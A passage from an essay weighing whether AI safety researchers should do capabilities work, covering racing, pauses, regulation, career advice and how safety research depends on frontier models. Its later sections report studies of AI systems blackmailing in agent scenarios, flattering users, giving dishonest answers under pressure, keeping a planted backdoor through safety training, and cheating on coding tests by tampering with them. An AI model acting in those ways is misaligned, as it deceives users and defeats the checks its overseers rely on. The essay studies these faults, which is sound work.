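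A warning can help even without an alternative, because both sides must believe in the danger before either can trust the other to hold back. A government that thinks the danger is science fiction will rush anyway. Neither side needs a safe design to be convinced that the danger is real. Some writers deny that racing is in a country's interest even now. Legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the US is not really in a race with China and that such a race wouldn't be worth running. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, holds that enthusiasts for racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect other options.

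Ngo objects to the argument for a different reason. He thinks people should choose as if they were deciding for many others as well as themselves. He argues that one person's choice helps set the norms of a field, and that others copy it because they trust that person or because the choice now seems acceptable. People who underestimate their influence also do more damage than people who overestimate it, and someone who saw the risk of AI early may well be right about other things too, and so have more effect than most. He adds that people who think alike tend to decide alike, so your choice is evidence of what people like you will choose, and that many moral traditions ask whether you could want everyone to act as you do.

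Researchers who leave together can affect a company even when none of them could alone. Suppose a company has 100 leading researchers, 30 of whom have serious doubts, and ten equally good people are waiting for jobs. Each of the 30 can truthfully say that leaving alone would make no difference, because the company would fill the place. But if all 30 leave, the company loses 20 people it can't replace.

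Ngo believes that safety-minded researchers in the AI industry excused their work by saying others would do it anyway, when those others were often safety-minded researchers making the same excuse. He also cites the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million. The grant looked like 3% of the billion dollars that donors had pledged, but only $133 million reportedly arrived, so it was more than a fifth of the total. Ngo adds that when two groups are both doing harm, the fact that either could have done it without the other makes both responsible.

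However, his rule leaves open whom you are choosing for. Refusal stops the work if you are choosing for everyone who builds AI, but if you are choosing only for people who already worry about safety, it leaves the work to those who don't, which is what Alexander feared. Ngo himself thinks nearly all capabilities researchers follow local incentives, so they are unlikely to copy a principled refusal. An Anthropic employee could even adopt the rule and conclude that every careful person should join a leading company.

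The effect that people worried about AI could have by refusing has also changed over time. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a 2026 reply to Ngo, notes that on a general index of AI ability, Meta's best model was one point behind Anthropic's in July 2024, and xAI's was one point behind OpenAI's a year later. By then, outsiders could have replaced much of what the safety-minded companies did. The existence of these rivals is weaker evidence that the same was true in 2018, when far fewer people believed that large language models were worth building. Some of the later rivals were also following a path that OpenAI had shown could attract users and investment.

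Refusal is also hard to keep up. A commenter from a small alignment group told Ngo that in early 2023 its members had discussed several promising ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thinking. The group published nothing about these ideas and got almost no credit for its silence, and it had trouble retaining people and raising money. The commenter worried more that people who keep giving up money and status will slowly talk themselves into believing that the tempting job is harmless. Another commenter replied that he could probably earn ten times as much in capabilities work but would much rather not die.

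### Delay, law and recruitment

A warning that offers no alternative can still delay a dangerous system, give lawmakers grounds to act, or keep people from joining the companies that build it.

A delay is useful only if developers have time to spare and something to do with it. A company that is well ahead can use its lead to work on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but only until rivals catch up. A company without a lead can drop out of the race and put its resources into public safety research, though the remaining developers are then as dangerous as before. A collective pause lasts longer but is also limited, because the computing power needed for a given level of performance has been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could match the paused leaders in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth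 in about four and a half. A pause might slow these efficiency gains, or AI that does research might speed them up.

Researchers also disagree about when to pause. Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, has argued that a pause would do much more good later, when systems are more dangerous, and that a voluntary pause now could use up the chance of a later one. Ngo is sceptical, and compares arguments of this general kind to those of an investor who sees a bubble but promises to sell just before it bursts. Shulman is right if pausing once makes people less willing to pause again, but pausing may be more like a habit, in which case an early pause would make a later one easier.

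Developers can partly avoid this argument by agreeing on the conditions beforehand. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to delay if a model has a certain dangerous capability and specified safeguards are not yet in place. A warning alone is enough to trigger such a commitment. But ending the delay requires safeguards that work, so a developer who makes the commitment has good reason to fund research into them.

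Law could make even more use of warnings, because it can shift the burden of proof. Aviation regulators certify aircraft without building any, and drug regulators can reject a bad drug without inventing a better one. Carlsmith would like AI law to work the same way, with a neutral body checking a developer's evidence of safety before the developer may proceed. Under such a law, a researcher would only need to show that the evidence is unsound, and the developer would have to find a better method. To be useful to the regulator, a warning would need to identify a hazard that someone can test for, and the regulator would need the expertise to judge the result and the power to refuse permission.

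This is much harder between countries. An American company would have to show its most valuable secrets to an international body whose staff might pass them to China, and a Chinese company would face the same risk with the United States. Secret research on algorithms is also much harder to detect than a data centre. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about regulation within one country and much less so about a treaty, although he thinks a large coalition could police computing power well enough to gain at least a few years.

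Keeping people away from the companies works only if good researchers are scarce and have somewhere else to go. One reader of Soares's request couldn't find a safety job outside the United States and asked whether it would be acceptable to do web development at OpenAI, or to work for a weaker AI company or a hedge fund that invested in AI. One answer was to build applications of existing AI and avoid even web development for a frontier company. Another was that the safety field should hire far more people. That would help, although another reader feared that some people would then threaten to take capabilities jobs to get paid.

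The number of people who refuse also matters, as the example of the 30 doubters shows. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* suggests a pledge for employees that takes effect only when enough of them have signed. Nobody would then have to give up a career for a symbolic protest, and the company would risk losing the whole group at once. But if success takes half the staff and only 5% share the concern, a pledge would mainly show the company how few they are, so they would first have to persuade their colleagues.

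## Do safety researchers need to do capabilities work to gain expertise?

People whose warnings are ignored often look for the reason in their own position. Capabilities researchers can easily dismiss a critic who has never trained a large model. The critic may also have no answer when a developer asks what to do instead, and usually learns of decisions after the company has made them. Capabilities work seems to solve these problems because it brings a track record, practical knowledge of what engineers can build, and a job among the people who decide what to build. Some people who think AI could be catastrophic therefore conclude that they should help advance it.

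The careers charity 80,000 Hours put the question to 22 people it thought well informed and published 11 of their replies anonymously in *Anonymous advice*. One respondent argued that much of the benefit of safety researchers comes from their influence on norms and organisations rather than from their research. This respondent wanted safety-minded people spread throughout the field, because ordinary AI researchers will have to put the important safety ideas into practice. Another said that criticism is far more powerful when it comes from a high performer, and advised spending at least 95% of one's working time on doing the job well and the rest on questioning what the company does.

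However, the only benefit of capabilities work that strictly requires advancing the field is a reputation for having done so. Someone can learn how models work by training old ones, and can serve on a safety team or a company's board without having made any model more capable.

### Learning by trying new things

307th, whose complaint that refusers lose their audience came up earlier, also thinks that refusing to do capabilities work makes them worse researchers. In a forum exchange between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, 307th described having and testing many ideas for improving deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Most didn't work, weren't new, or turned out to be more complicated. 307th argued that a researcher who shied away from every such idea would have learned much less. They would also have been more frightened of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), because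 their untested ideas would all have looked like breakthroughs, and their caution would not have delayed AGI.

307th thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the field's best-known pessimists, would become more effective at alignment and less convinced that AGI was close if he spent six months trying to make an AI good at Atari video games. 307th also mentioned a prospective doctoral student who feared having to do capabilities research and had been advised to choose something unimportant. 307th thought this was bad advice, since people have the most to learn early in their careers and are least likely to speed AI up then.

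Several readers agreed that people learn by doing but denied that this requires advancing the field. One had spent six months studying reinforcement learning and the design behind large language models without going beyond what others had achieved, and didn't count that as capabilities work. Another suggested reimplementing published results and exploring how robust they are. A researcher who did stumble on a real advance could choose not to publish or pursue it.

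307th answered that reading about what has worked is very different from trying to find something new. Reimplementing published work partly answers this objection, because a copied experiment can fail in instructive ways. But someone copying a published result knows it can be reached, so they get less practice at judging when to give up on a new idea, which may be much of what experience teaches. A better answer is that people can practise on new problems that hardly matter to the frontier. One reader thought most doctorates in machine learning do not meaningfully advance general capabilities, and gave the example of earlier work that tuned small language networks for single tasks. The reader also doubted that a new Atari record would matter much. If so, 307th's own example is closer to practice than to the work Soares asked people to stop.

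307th's forecasts also bear on the claim that practical experience improves judgement. In the same exchange, 307th thought AGI was still a long way off, partly because ChatGPT had been much worse than expected, and doubted that training on more and more data would be enough without new insights. Language models have improved a great deal since then. One person's forecast proves little, but it does show that hands-on experience doesn't guarantee good judgement about timing.

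Rob Bensinger, who wrote up Soares's views on AI companies in a forum post, says that unpublished capabilities work still hastens AGI somewhat because information leaks, though potentially much less than published work does. Even announcing that something can be done, without saying how, helps others do it. One expert in the 80,000 Hours collection expected that teams promising to be private when it matters would publish clues in the meantime, reasoning that they couldn't otherwise hire good people.

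The safety company Conjecture gives an encouraging example in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). By its account, a small circle of people around the computer game AI Dungeon knew for a few years that language models do better when prompted to write out their reasoning. Companies began to train models to do this only after the trick became widely known, and Conjecture believes this delay slowed progress drastically. So a discovery can stay obscure for years, at least when it sounds like a curiosity and few people are looking for it.

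### How much one researcher speeds AI up

In a separate discussion, a commenter estimated that 10% more people doing capabilities work would probably speed up AI progress by about 3%. The commenter seems to have been Paul Christiano, who led early research on RLHF at OpenAI, since a reply credits them with early work on human feedback. They assumed that researchers get in one another's way more as their number grows, and that much of AI's progress comes from computing power, which extra researchers don't supply. The commenter called this a rough argument that should be checked against the facts of each case.

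307th also guessed, for similar reasons, that progress would slow by 5–10% if 20% of capabilities researchers left. The two guesses are consistent if the pace of progress is proportional to the number of researchers to the power of 0.3, since 10% more researchers would then make it 2.9% faster and 20% fewer would make it 6.5% slower. But both guesses rest on the same assumptions, so their agreement does little to confirm them.

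On these figures, if AGI is ten years away, 10% more researchers would bring it forward by about three and a half months. One of the 80,000 Hours experts used the roughly 6,000 authors who attended NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in 2021 as a measure of the field's size. In a field that size, one more person working for the whole ten years would bring AGI forward by only about four hours.

By the same rough reasoning, one person's year of training in capabilities would hasten AGI by less than half an hour. If the world has 1,000 safety researchers, together they would lose about 18 days of one person's time. The trainee would give up a whole year of safety work, which on these numbers is the main loss. The training would be worthwhile if it improved the trainee's later safety work by more than about a year's worth.

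This calculation uses averages, but another expert thought that the best researchers and engineers each account for a large share of progress. Someone who contributed as much as 500 average researchers would bring AGI forward by almost three months. This is a problem for anyone who does capabilities work to gain standing, because the people companies listen to most are those who have achieved a great deal, and they have also done the most to speed up AI.

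Christiano argued that safety researchers cause a small part of total capabilities progress, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway. Conjecture replied that such estimates understate the harm, because AI ability grows exponentially for long stretches, so a small early gain has large effects later.

Even if AI ability grows exponentially, an early gain does not necessarily speed up development more than a later one. If ability doubles every year, a discovery that raises it by 1% brings any future level of ability forward by about five days, whether it comes now or in ten years, although the absolute gain grows over time. An early gain has a larger effect on the date only if it also makes later progress faster, for example by attracting investors or other researchers to a promising method. That can happen, but it depends on the discovery and on how widely people hear about it, so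 a student's unpublished experiment is unlikely to have this effect.

Conjecture's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that capabilities work brings money, prestige and publications, so people will find plausible reasons to do it whether or not those reasons are good. Any one group can also go ahead without asking the others, so the most optimistic group tends to decide for everyone. Conjecture therefore wants an overwhelming case before anyone advances capabilities for the sake of alignment. Someone with a lucrative offer from an AI company has particular reason to doubt that the job would be as educational as it seems.

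### When safety work advances capabilities

Researchers who avoid capabilities jobs can still advance capabilities through safety work, and Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to keep this side effect to a minimum. One defender of that approach gave the example of truthfulness, which requires a system to have accurate beliefs, attach the right confidence to them and report them honestly. Accuracy is a general capability, so the defender argued that safety researchers should work on confidence and honesty and leave accuracy to others. The defender also considered training computer vision systems to withstand deliberately misleading images a safe choice for safety researchers, because it made the systems somewhat worse at recognising ordinary images. If such training ever became the best way to improve ordinary accuracy, the defender expected many capabilities researchers to take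 it up and thought safety researchers should then move on.

Christiano thought this asked researchers to give up too much. Companies hesitate to sell systems that confidently make false statements, so even pure honesty research makes AI more valuable. He would rather have ten units of safety and one unit of capabilities than one unit of safety and no capabilities, where each unit takes about the same labour. He judges a project by its safety progress minus X times how much it accelerates AI, where X is how much safety one would give up to avoid a unit of acceleration. In his example, the mixed project is better if X is below 9.

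His opponents replied that making a product more valuable differs from making it more intelligent, and that only greater intelligence counts as a gain in general capabilities. The distinction is useful, though sales also pay for the next model. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (Khoja 2024) reports tests of dozens of open language models on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated closely with general ability. A researcher who improves such a score may therefore have improved the model generally, and may also have worked on a problem that bigger models would have solved anyway. The paper advises safety researchers to choose problems that scale does not solve. That advice is harder to follow for somebody who has never learned what scale does solve, which modestly supports 307th's position.

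### Work that needs calendar time

Soares gives X a very high value because he thinks alignment lacks calendar time. His *A note about differential technological development* illustrates this with a simple model in which aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of them into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish those in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people join in, because each step within a piece depends on the one before.

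If AGI is 26 years away, the sequential work can be finished with one year to spare. Research that brings AGI two years closer leaves only 24 years, which is too few to finish it. In this model, that acceleration is fatal even if the same research completes all 900 years of the divisible work. So a researcher could be right that their project helps alignment more than capabilities and still do harm.

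Soares thinks that the work of observing existing models' behaviour can mostly be divided among thousands of people working at once, while developing a theory of how minds pursue goals is more sequential. In the worst case, he says, it could take a new generation who grew up with a half-finished theory to see how to complete it, as he believes happened in parts of mathematics and in quantum physics. He has also observed that able newcomers to alignment tend to pursue their own directions, so having four times as many researchers doesn't cut the time needed to a quarter.

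One of the 80,000 Hours experts offered a version of the argument that concedes more to the other side. Suppose a problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study but 10 years with one, and that somebody will end humanity by misusing AGI five years after it is invented. Researchers can solve half of the problem in those five years, so they must solve the other half beforehand, which takes ten years. If capabilities work makes AGI arrive in eight years instead of ten, they will not finish in time.

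But suppose the more capable models built along the way also speed up the early research, so that the problem would take 15 years without AGI instead of 20. The researchers can then finish slightly more than half of it in eight years, and they succeed. The argument therefore depends on whether better models speed up the sequential work. Soares thinks current capabilities work mostly helps with the divisible part.

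307th disagreed, and thought that developing a theory of minds needs capabilities research, because a theorist who cannot build a system and watch it fail cannot discover mistakes. Another reader wrote that much conceptual work on alignment is confused because it lacks real examples, which systems closer to AGI would provide. The reply was that researchers could get such examples from small networks whose workings they can fully trace. Studying small systems may settle some points of theory, but nobody can be sure in advance that a large system will behave the same way.

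Some readers could not tell what "serial" research was, and one asked whether the same model applied to building AGI. If capabilities research is also bottlenecked by work that must be done in sequence, a project that adds only to the work that can be divided won't bring AGI closer, and Soares's objection to that project fails. The reader suspected that Soares thinks little sequential work remains before AGI. If little does remain, the asymmetry between safety and capabilities research is real, but that is a forecast about AI that doesn't follow from the model.

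How much of the work can be divided among people may also change. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes that research is limited either by the labour and equipment available or by the means of dividing work and combining the results, whichever is scarcer. It counts teams of AI agents among those means because they let one project use more computing power at once. If such tools improved enough, alignment research that now takes 25 years might take less time. They would also help capabilities research, perhaps more than alignment research, because engineers can often check quickly whether a change has improved a model.

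According to Bensinger, Soares accepts that more capable systems would teach researchers new things about alignment, and that some of the work will have to wait for AGI. He wants the field to run experiments as well as theorise. But he argues that researchers already have plenty of systems to study, and that their understanding lags far behind what those systems can do. His position would allow a safety researcher to spend six months training old models. He and 307th disagree mainly about whether that researcher also needs to push beyond the state of the art.

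### Jobs that teach and jobs that give influence

By my count, four of the eleven experts who answered 80,000 Hours were opposed to capabilities work or sceptical of it by default. The other seven would accept some of it, usually with conditions. 80,000 Hours chose whom to ask, and half of those it asked didn't answer, so the split is weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks.

One expert recommended technical jobs at AI companies to people early in their careers, because the skills they gained would probably outweigh their contribution to capabilities. The same expert warned against jobs that involve raising money for a company or generating excitement about its results, since these speed up AI considerably and teach little that is useful for safety work. Another expert objected mainly to research that removes an obstacle to AGI, such as making the training of large models more efficient,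 and advised against it even when it would help someone's career. However, this expert told students not to worry, because very few student projects end up mattering.

The advice is different for people who want influence. One expert favoured learning on the job, with precautions, but would take a capabilities role to lobby for safety only if it was very senior. Junior researchers can learn a lot but decide very little. Reaching a senior role takes years, and the same expert listed faster AI progress among the reasons safety-minded people might not reach influential positions in time. Someone who plans to learn first and influence the company later would therefore spend a long time helping it while having almost no say in what it does.

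Safety researchers who take capabilities jobs may also become less worried about AI risk. Two of the experts raised this concern, though both were open to such jobs. One said that people at the companies tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy, and suspected that this was largely due to wishful thinking and the wish to fit in. The other imagined someone who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, makes friends among AI researchers, comes to admire the systems and ends up believing that the risk is overblown, without hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. They recommended spending time outside the companies and keeping friends who worry about AI. A third expert advised against getting used to a salary that would make it hard to leave.

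Someone who works with AI systems every day may become less worried because they have learned that the danger is smaller than they thought, or because they have adopted their colleagues' opinions. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened. Either way, a company that hires its critics can end up with fewer critics, even if it never tries to silence them.

One expert cared most about relations between the companies, believing that the risk depends heavily on whether the first few to develop transformative AI can trust one another enough to agree on rules and enforce them. On this view, a capabilities job would be worth taking if the person could convince one company, without deception, that another was a full percentage point less likely to cheat, but a tenth of a point might not be enough. Few people could tell whether they would have enough effect, and the expert advised anyone who couldn't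 to stay out of capabilities research altogether. This kind of influence also depends more on character and contacts than on skill at building models.

### Whether safety research needs the most capable models

AI companies make a related argument about the models researchers need, rather than the skills. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, from 2023, says that a major reason the company exists is its belief that safety research has to be done on frontier systems. Altman wrote the same year, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, though he wanted safety progress to increase relative to capabilities progress. That January, according to the *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, he had gone further, calling capabilities and alignment "almost the same thing" and saying that deep learning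 would solve all of these problems.

*The Checklist*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, says that the company's safety work depends largely on its access to frontier technology, and warns that botching a training run or missing a change of method would put that access at risk. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says that nobody can foresee every problem from theory, so developers must test systems in the real world. All of these statements come from people at companies that sell frontier models. Even if the statements are correct, they show that safety researchers should have access to the models, but not that those researchers should help build them.

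A 2026 analysis tested how often AI safety research depended on frontier models. It covered 521 papers and blog posts published between 2019 and 2025, taken from three annual reviews of the field. An AI model, GPT-5.6-sol, read each one along with information about the best models of the time, and scored how far the main result depended on frontier capabilities. It could not classify 44 of them, which left 477.

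| Score | Meaning | Example | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result needs no AI model | Definitions and proofs about reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in the way its makers score it | 59 (12.4%) |
| 2 | Smaller, older or specialised models are enough | A defence against unforeseen failures, shown on a small Llama 2 model | 248 (52.0%) |
| 3 | Stronger models help, but weaker ones also show the result | Tests in which models acting as company agents resorted to blackmail | 157 (32.9%) |
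| 4 | The result requires frontier capabilities or access | OpenAI's training of its o1 model to reason about safety rules before answering | 13 (2.7%) |

Researchers could thus have established 64.4% of the 477 results without frontier models, and only 13 results depended on them. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety research generally has to take place at the frontier, although stronger models did materially improve about a third of the results.

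Highly cited papers depended more on frontier models. Among the 96 scored papers with the most citations per year, 47.9% received a 3 and 7.3% (seven papers) received a 4. Those seven are more than half of the 13 frontier-dependent contributions. These figures would support the companies if they had said that frontier models contribute unusually to the best-known safety research. Even so, 44.8% of the highly cited papers scored 1 or 2. Citations are also an imperfect guide to importance, because a result about a famous new model attracts attention for reasons other than its value to safety.

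Scores differed even more between kinds of research. All 43 contributions on theory scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 on interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, but 62.5% of those on evaluations and benchmarks scored 3. Research on controlling and monitoring AI had the highest share of frontier-dependent results, at 8.9%. This makes sense, because a system for catching a deceptive model is hard to test on a model too weak to deceive. The study concludes that most safety research could continue during a pause at the frontier, but that work on evaluation, control and the supervision of advanced systems could slow.

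Dependence hasn't risen since 2023. Before then, 88.0% of contributions scored 1 or 2. That share fell to 61.3% in 2023, after capable chatbots had arrived, and has changed little since. The share scoring 4 fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025, while the models improved greatly.

The low figure for frontier dependence seems fairly robust. The classifier scored a sample of 100 contributions under three sets of instructions. No contribution got a 4 under the standard or stricter instructions, and only five did under instructions that leaned towards the companies' view. The line between 2 and 3 is much less certain. When the author scored ten contributions by hand, the classifier agreed on only five, and every disagreement was about that line. The classifier usually gave the higher score, so the estimated share of work that stronger models helped may be too high.

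Errors could also affect the top score. OpenAI's o1 paper received a 4 partly because it reported no weaker model that showed the main result, but the method might still work on one. On the other hand, the annual reviews leave out any safety research that companies keep private, which probably includes the most frontier-dependent work.

### Access to models and skill in building them

"Non-frontier" is a relative term. DeepSeek-R1 chose blackmail in 79% of trials of the main scenario in the blackmail tests, and the classifier treated this as evidence that researchers didn't need a frontier model. But R1 was a recent product of capabilities research, and no one could have run those tests on the models of 2019. Similarly, the jump in 2023 came once capable chatbots let safety researchers take up questions that earlier systems could not have helped them with. The analysis therefore can't show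 that safety would have advanced as far if capabilities research had stopped years ago. It does support Soares's narrower claim that researchers now have plenty of systems to study, at least outside the fields where they test the newest ones.

It also provides almost no evidence about expertise, because the scores contain no information about researchers' careers. A researcher might spend three years training large models at a company, then invent a defence on a small, freely available one. The paper would score a 2, even if its author could never have written it without those three years. Another researcher who learned everything from old models at a university might receive the same score. To find out whether capabilities work makes better safety researchers, we would need to compare people of similar ability who did and didn't do it.

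The closest thing to evidence is the frontier companies' publication record. These companies contributed to 36.3% of the papers with known affiliations but 52.0% of the highly cited ones. About 30% of their papers were highly cited, compared with 16% of the others. Access to frontier models is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since 47.3% of the companies' safety papers scored only 1 or 2. Experience building models could explain some of it, but so could the companies' money, fame and ability to hire people who would have written influential papers anywhere. Many of the companies' authors also presumably worked on safety teams and learned from colleagues who built models, but didn't build any themselves.

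The figure for evaluations is the most relevant to people who issue warnings, because the most common way to warn without proposing an alternative is to test a system and report that it is dangerous. Evaluation is also the work that benefits most from strong models. But testers can evaluate a model without having helped build it, and an ordinary account may be enough if the model is already on sale. Testing a model before its release requires the company's permission, which years of capabilities work at another company would not necessarily get them.

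## Will capability researchers take up safety through their own work?

Capability researchers might start working on safety even if no one warns them, because the faults of their own systems hinder their work. Kaj Sotala gives the example of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human feedback before it released ChatGPT. When people asked it about something it had no information about, it produced confident nonsense. Several people told Sotala that the answers read like a student bluffing through an exam essay.

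Anyone who builds a question-answering system wants users to trust its answers, so even a researcher with no interest in safety has a reason to find out why it bluffs and stop it. That work addresses a simple form of deception, one of the things safety researchers fear most in advanced systems. Sotala expects more such cases as capabilities improve. By the time anyone builds AGI, researchers would have years of experience with deception in simpler systems, and some of the lessons might carry over. He doesn't expect much from InstructGPT alone, but hopes that many small insights will add up.

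Sotala himself saw a problem with this. Developers can only reward answers that look good to them. These are usually correct, but enough training to look good may produce answers that look good and are wrong, so a developer who tries to stop the bluffing may end up making it more convincing. One commenter objected that the same reasoning would wrongly suggest that people who are rewarded for seeming friendly aren't really friendly, when many of them are. That is a fair reason to think the bad outcome isn't inevitable, but it is little help in judging how likely it is.

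Other readers doubted that capability researchers learn much about what they build. One compared them to an engineer who tries a new engine design and learns only that it runs better or worse than expected. To learn more, the engineer would have to open the engine and install thermometers and pressure gauges. Sotala replied that you need an engine before you can put gauges in it, and that researchers would turn to understanding their systems once tinkering stopped producing results. But tinkering has kept producing results, so by his reasoning researchers could start trying to understand their systems very late.

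### If the worried researchers left

307th also expected safety to merge with ordinary AI research, because people will want household robots that don't roll over the cat. 307th argued that worried researchers should stay in capabilities for now. Suppose 20% of capability researchers are very concerned about alignment and could all move into alignment research together. If they stay, interest in alignment grows across the field as AI becomes more impressive, and the leading organisations make a concerted effort to deal with the danger. If they leave, capabilities progress slows by only 5–10%, and at first they have little concrete to work on. The researchers who remain in capabilities were the least worried to begin with, and they get used to ignoring alignment researchers. Three years before transformative AI arrives, alignment research is further along than it would have been, but the researchers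 who left have no sympathisers among the people building the systems.

A slowdown of 5–10% would stretch ten years of progress to between ten and a half and eleven. This guess treats the worried 20% as typical researchers, but *Reshaping the AI Industry*, a forum post from 2022, says that the top researchers are orders of magnitude more productive than the median. Under the previous section's rule of thumb, in which progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.3, losing people who do half of the field's work would slow progress by 19%, while losing people who do a twentieth of it would slow progress by 1.5%.

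307th doesn't mention that diminishing returns also give the 20% a reason to leave. The same post quotes a ratio of 49 units of other AI research to one of safety research. If that is roughly right, their move to safety would make the field almost eleven times as large. Under the same rule, safety research would go about twice as fast, and capabilities research would slow by 6.5%. The newcomers would probably be less productive than this assumes, at least at first, but they would have to be nearly useless for the move to look bad on these numbers alone.

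307th's case therefore rests on the claim about who stays, and its strength depends on whether all the worried researchers leave or only some. If capability researchers work in teams of ten, and the 20% who are worried are scattered among them at random, 89% of teams have at least one worried member. If half of the worried researchers leave and the rest spread out again, 69% of teams still have one. The figure falls to zero only when all of them leave. So the argument is good against a mass exodus, which Soares's request to stop amounted to, but weak against any one person leaving. It also assumes that worried researchers stay worried and speak up, which several of the 80,000 Hours experts had reason to doubt.

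### Faults that shrink as models improve

A researcher who wants to fix faults has to notice them first. Wide use can expose rare faults that testing misses. A tester who reads 500 transcripts has a 95% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, but if a product handles a million tasks a day, about 100 users will encounter it daily. Having more users doesn't help if they can't recognise the fault. Users also can't report faults that will appear only in systems stronger than those on sale.

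Khoja's advice to work on problems that scale does not solve comes from a larger study of which faults shrink as models improve. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Each model's capability score was the weighted sum of its test scores that best separated the models from one another (the first principal component), which captured about 71% of the variation. They reversed safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical, 0% if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%.

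| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 79% |
| Calibration error | Has confidence that matches its accuracy | 20% |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −28% to −43% |
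| MACHIAVELLI | Commits few ethical violations in text adventure games | −53% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't echo the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −81% to −88% |

The last row is close to true by definition, since more knowledge of biology includes more knowledge of dangerous biology. The contrast between the first row and the sycophancy row is more interesting, because more capable models were better at recognising what is right but flattered users more.

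These results bear on Sotala's argument only indirectly. A high correlation means that a fault shrinks as models grow, even if nobody works on it. When the correlation is low or negative, somebody has to work on the fault deliberately, but the result doesn't show whether anybody will. Developers have an obvious motive to make models resist jailbreaks, because a chatbot that explains how to commit crimes is bad publicity. Sycophancy is a harder case for Sotala's argument, because it grew with capability and, as Cheng and colleagues found, users like it.

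The models in that study are now old, but later work has mostly refined its conclusions. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguished making things up out of ignorance from contradicting what the model itself says when asked neutrally, two faults that are easy to confuse in Sotala's example. It put each model in a situation that rewarded a false answer, such as drafting a press statement, then asked about the same fact neutrally and checked whether the two answers conflicted. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87% with accuracy but −60% with honesty, and no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Models thus seem to make things up less as they learn more, but they don't seem to contradict their own neutral answers any less. Commercial pressure may not help much with these contradictions, because the user who asks for a misleading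 press statement may be happy with it, and the people it misleads are not the developer's customers.

Developers can also think they are fixing a fault when they aren't. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same safety property often ranked the models quite differently. One widely used bias test includes a question about Maria and John, who both go to the gym, and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model may say John, but so may one that reasons badly, and accuracy on this test followed reasoning ability more closely than other measures of bias. This test is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model. A company could therefore see its score improve as its models get better at reasoning and believe it was reducing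 their prejudice.

An AI agent's safety seems to depend more on what its developer does than on how capable the model is. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that more knowledgeable models completed more tasks but were somewhat more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge and safety in those scenarios was −44% among 21 models but only −16% among 40, so the effect may be small or absent. Models with similar capability scores had different safety scores depending on the developer. A review, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), likewise reports that safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than growth in capability would predict. Both findings suggest that safety work is effective when developers choose to do it, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that capability researchers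 will take it up.

But developers can only aim training at faults they know about. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, describes the computing power needed to correct a fault as proportional to the size of the model raised to some power α. If α is below 1, the computing power needed grows more slowly than the model. In a small pilot on open models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, α was about −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky attitudes that the models expressed. A model 100 times as large would need about nine times as much computing power to correct the attitudes, and slightly less to correct the false answers. Canale also planted a backdoor, a fault that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the prompt. When the trigger was known, between 128 and 256 training examples removed the backdoor. When it was not, safety training failed to remove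 the backdoor at four of the five model sizes.

### Cheating on coding tasks

Cheating by coding models is a good test of Sotala's argument because it hurts the developer directly. Companies train models to write software by rewarding code that passes automatic tests, and a model can earn the reward by tampering with the tests or looking up the answers. Customers may then get software that doesn't work, and the company may misjudge how good its model is.

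According to NIST, the US government's standards institute, AI companies began to encounter cheating by their models as they relied more on reinforcement learning, and they have described efforts to prevent it in training and reduce it in released models. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91% on one benchmark under ordinary conditions but 82% under stricter ones. Cursor also reported that its own model had the largest such gap in the study on another benchmark, a result it had little reason to publish except to make its other findings more credible. Anthropic tested its models on coding problems that were impossible to solve honestly. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the company's report, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, compared with 45% for the earlier Opus 4.6. When the instructions forbade cheating, the rates fell to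 20% and 37.5%, respectively.

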